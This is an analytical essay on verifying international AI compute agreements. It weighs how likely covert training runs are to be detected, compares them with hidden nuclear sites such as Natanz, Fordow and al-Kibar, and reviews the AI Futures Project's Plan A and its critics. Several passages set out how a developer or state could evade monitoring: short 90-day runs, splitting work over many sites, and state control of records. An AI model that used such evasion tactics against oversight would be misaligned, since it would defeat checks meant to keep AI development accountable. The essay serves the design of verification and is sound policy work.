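The company would struggle to hide a run because its suppliers, electricity utility and staff have separate interests, which makes the checks close to independent. Concealing the run within a larger business would not help much. Parshall calculates that a 10^27 FLOP run at a single site would take about 20,000 H100s for two years and draw 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide that, and inspectors could visit all of them. The company's best chance is probably to finish quickly, since it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, before investigators have followed up a suspicious record.

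For the private group, the 74 percent comes from Parshall's inspection formula. Making 2,650 random inspections a year would very probably expose a 10^26 run. The same number would have only a 26 percent chance of catching a 10^25 run, which uses 13 sites, and less than a 5 percent chance of catching a 10^24 run, which needs two. Small groups also need fewer accomplices, so informants tend to miss the same projects that inspectors miss.

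The three checks on the state would give a 40 percent chance of escape if they were independent. The table assumes a 50 percent chance that the state's control of records, territory and staff defeats all three together, which raises the chance of escape to 70 percent. A foreign verifier would then depend almost entirely on its own satellites and spies. People disagree about how well those would work. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A, one critic guessed that espionage would expose a large covert project more than 70 percent of the time, though in a world that had also dismantled its AI chip industry. With a 70 percent chance of detection, cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than 2.3 times the penalty.

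### What hidden nuclear sites suggest

The best-known cases of states hiding large technical projects from inspectors involve nuclear sites. Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2001. An exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002, satellite images published that December showed the construction, and international inspectors visited in February 2003. Iran was still several years from enriching uranium there on a large scale.

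Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it. Western intelligence agencies had followed the project for some time before then. Iran said that construction began in 2007, but satellite images showed work at the site as early as 2002. The plant began enriching uranium about two years after the announcement.

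Syria started building a reactor at al-Kibar around 2001, with help from North Korea according to American officials. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for, because Syria had disguised its shape. Photographs taken inside the building revealed its purpose in early 2007, and Israel bombed the site that September, shortly before the reactor could start. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded only in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

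The three sites stayed hidden for a combined 10 to 15 years or so, depending on when work at Fordow really began. Three discoveries in that time would correspond to a yearly chance of discovery of roughly 20 to 27 percent. This estimate is very crude and probably too high, because it leaves out any site that nobody has found. For Fordow, though, it is too low, because the agencies knew about the site before they announced it.

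In each case, people supplied information that satellites could not, and the discovery came before the site was fully working. A verifier of AI training could not count on so much time. Natanz was exposed the fastest, and that took more than a year. An AI developer with chips and a building ready could complete several 90-day runs in that time.

Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces, sometimes years later, but training a model leaves no such residue. The chips that train an illegal model can also run a chatbot, whereas centrifuges have few innocent uses. Bombing ended the reactor project at al-Kibar, but bombing a data center would not destroy a model that its developer had already copied elsewhere.

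Verification is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons in some ways, partly because few companies make advanced chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes that, with certain preparations, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than problems states have already managed in nuclear arms control. This conclusion applies especially to AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips. It is much less reassuring about the 208 chips that a private group could spread over 13 sites.

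### How much computing would stay unmonitored

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, gives an 80 percent range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI computing that a covert Chinese project could keep. This range assumes a one-year head start and competent American enforcement. An earlier start or careless enforcement could leave more computing unmonitored.

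According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan also assumes that the necessary verification technology would take one or two years to develop and that governments would have about ten years before computing power they cannot track becomes practical.

Even a small share of the world's chips could be a large number. In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already brought more than that into China by the end of 2025.

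A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so Plan A could not enforce California's threshold against it. The plan is meant to keep a covert project too far behind to win. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. In the group's model, such a project has about a 10 percent chance of developing undetected, before 2040, AI that outperforms top human experts. The group thinks there is around a 50 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or seriously weaken by then.

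Several critics focus on that second risk. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. Friedman also objects to calling the system "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the initial chip declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. The project concedes that many of the essential verification systems do not exist yet. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make computing visible but gives the two governments no procedure for making decisions together.

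Others disagree about whether the two governments would want to cheat. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects that countries frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to start a covert project. Another replied that fear would make them agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

The gain from cheating also depends on what others are allowed to do. A member of the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A, because legal AI would keep improving, but might bring a large one if the rest of the world had stopped. The critic who trusted espionage was less worried, arguing that even a very capable secret AI would have little to work with in a world without large data centers or many robots, and that the hidden chips would mostly wear out after about five years.

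Algorithmic progress raises the hardest objection to answer, because Plan A would make AI research public and a covert project could follow it. If methods kept improving threefold each year, as they have recently, a project with a thirtieth of the computing power could in about three years match what the leading companies had before the agreement. If methods improved by only 50 percent a year, it would take more than eight years. The AI Futures Project expects publication to slow progress, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can copy. But a podcast host reported that one of the plan's authors conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.
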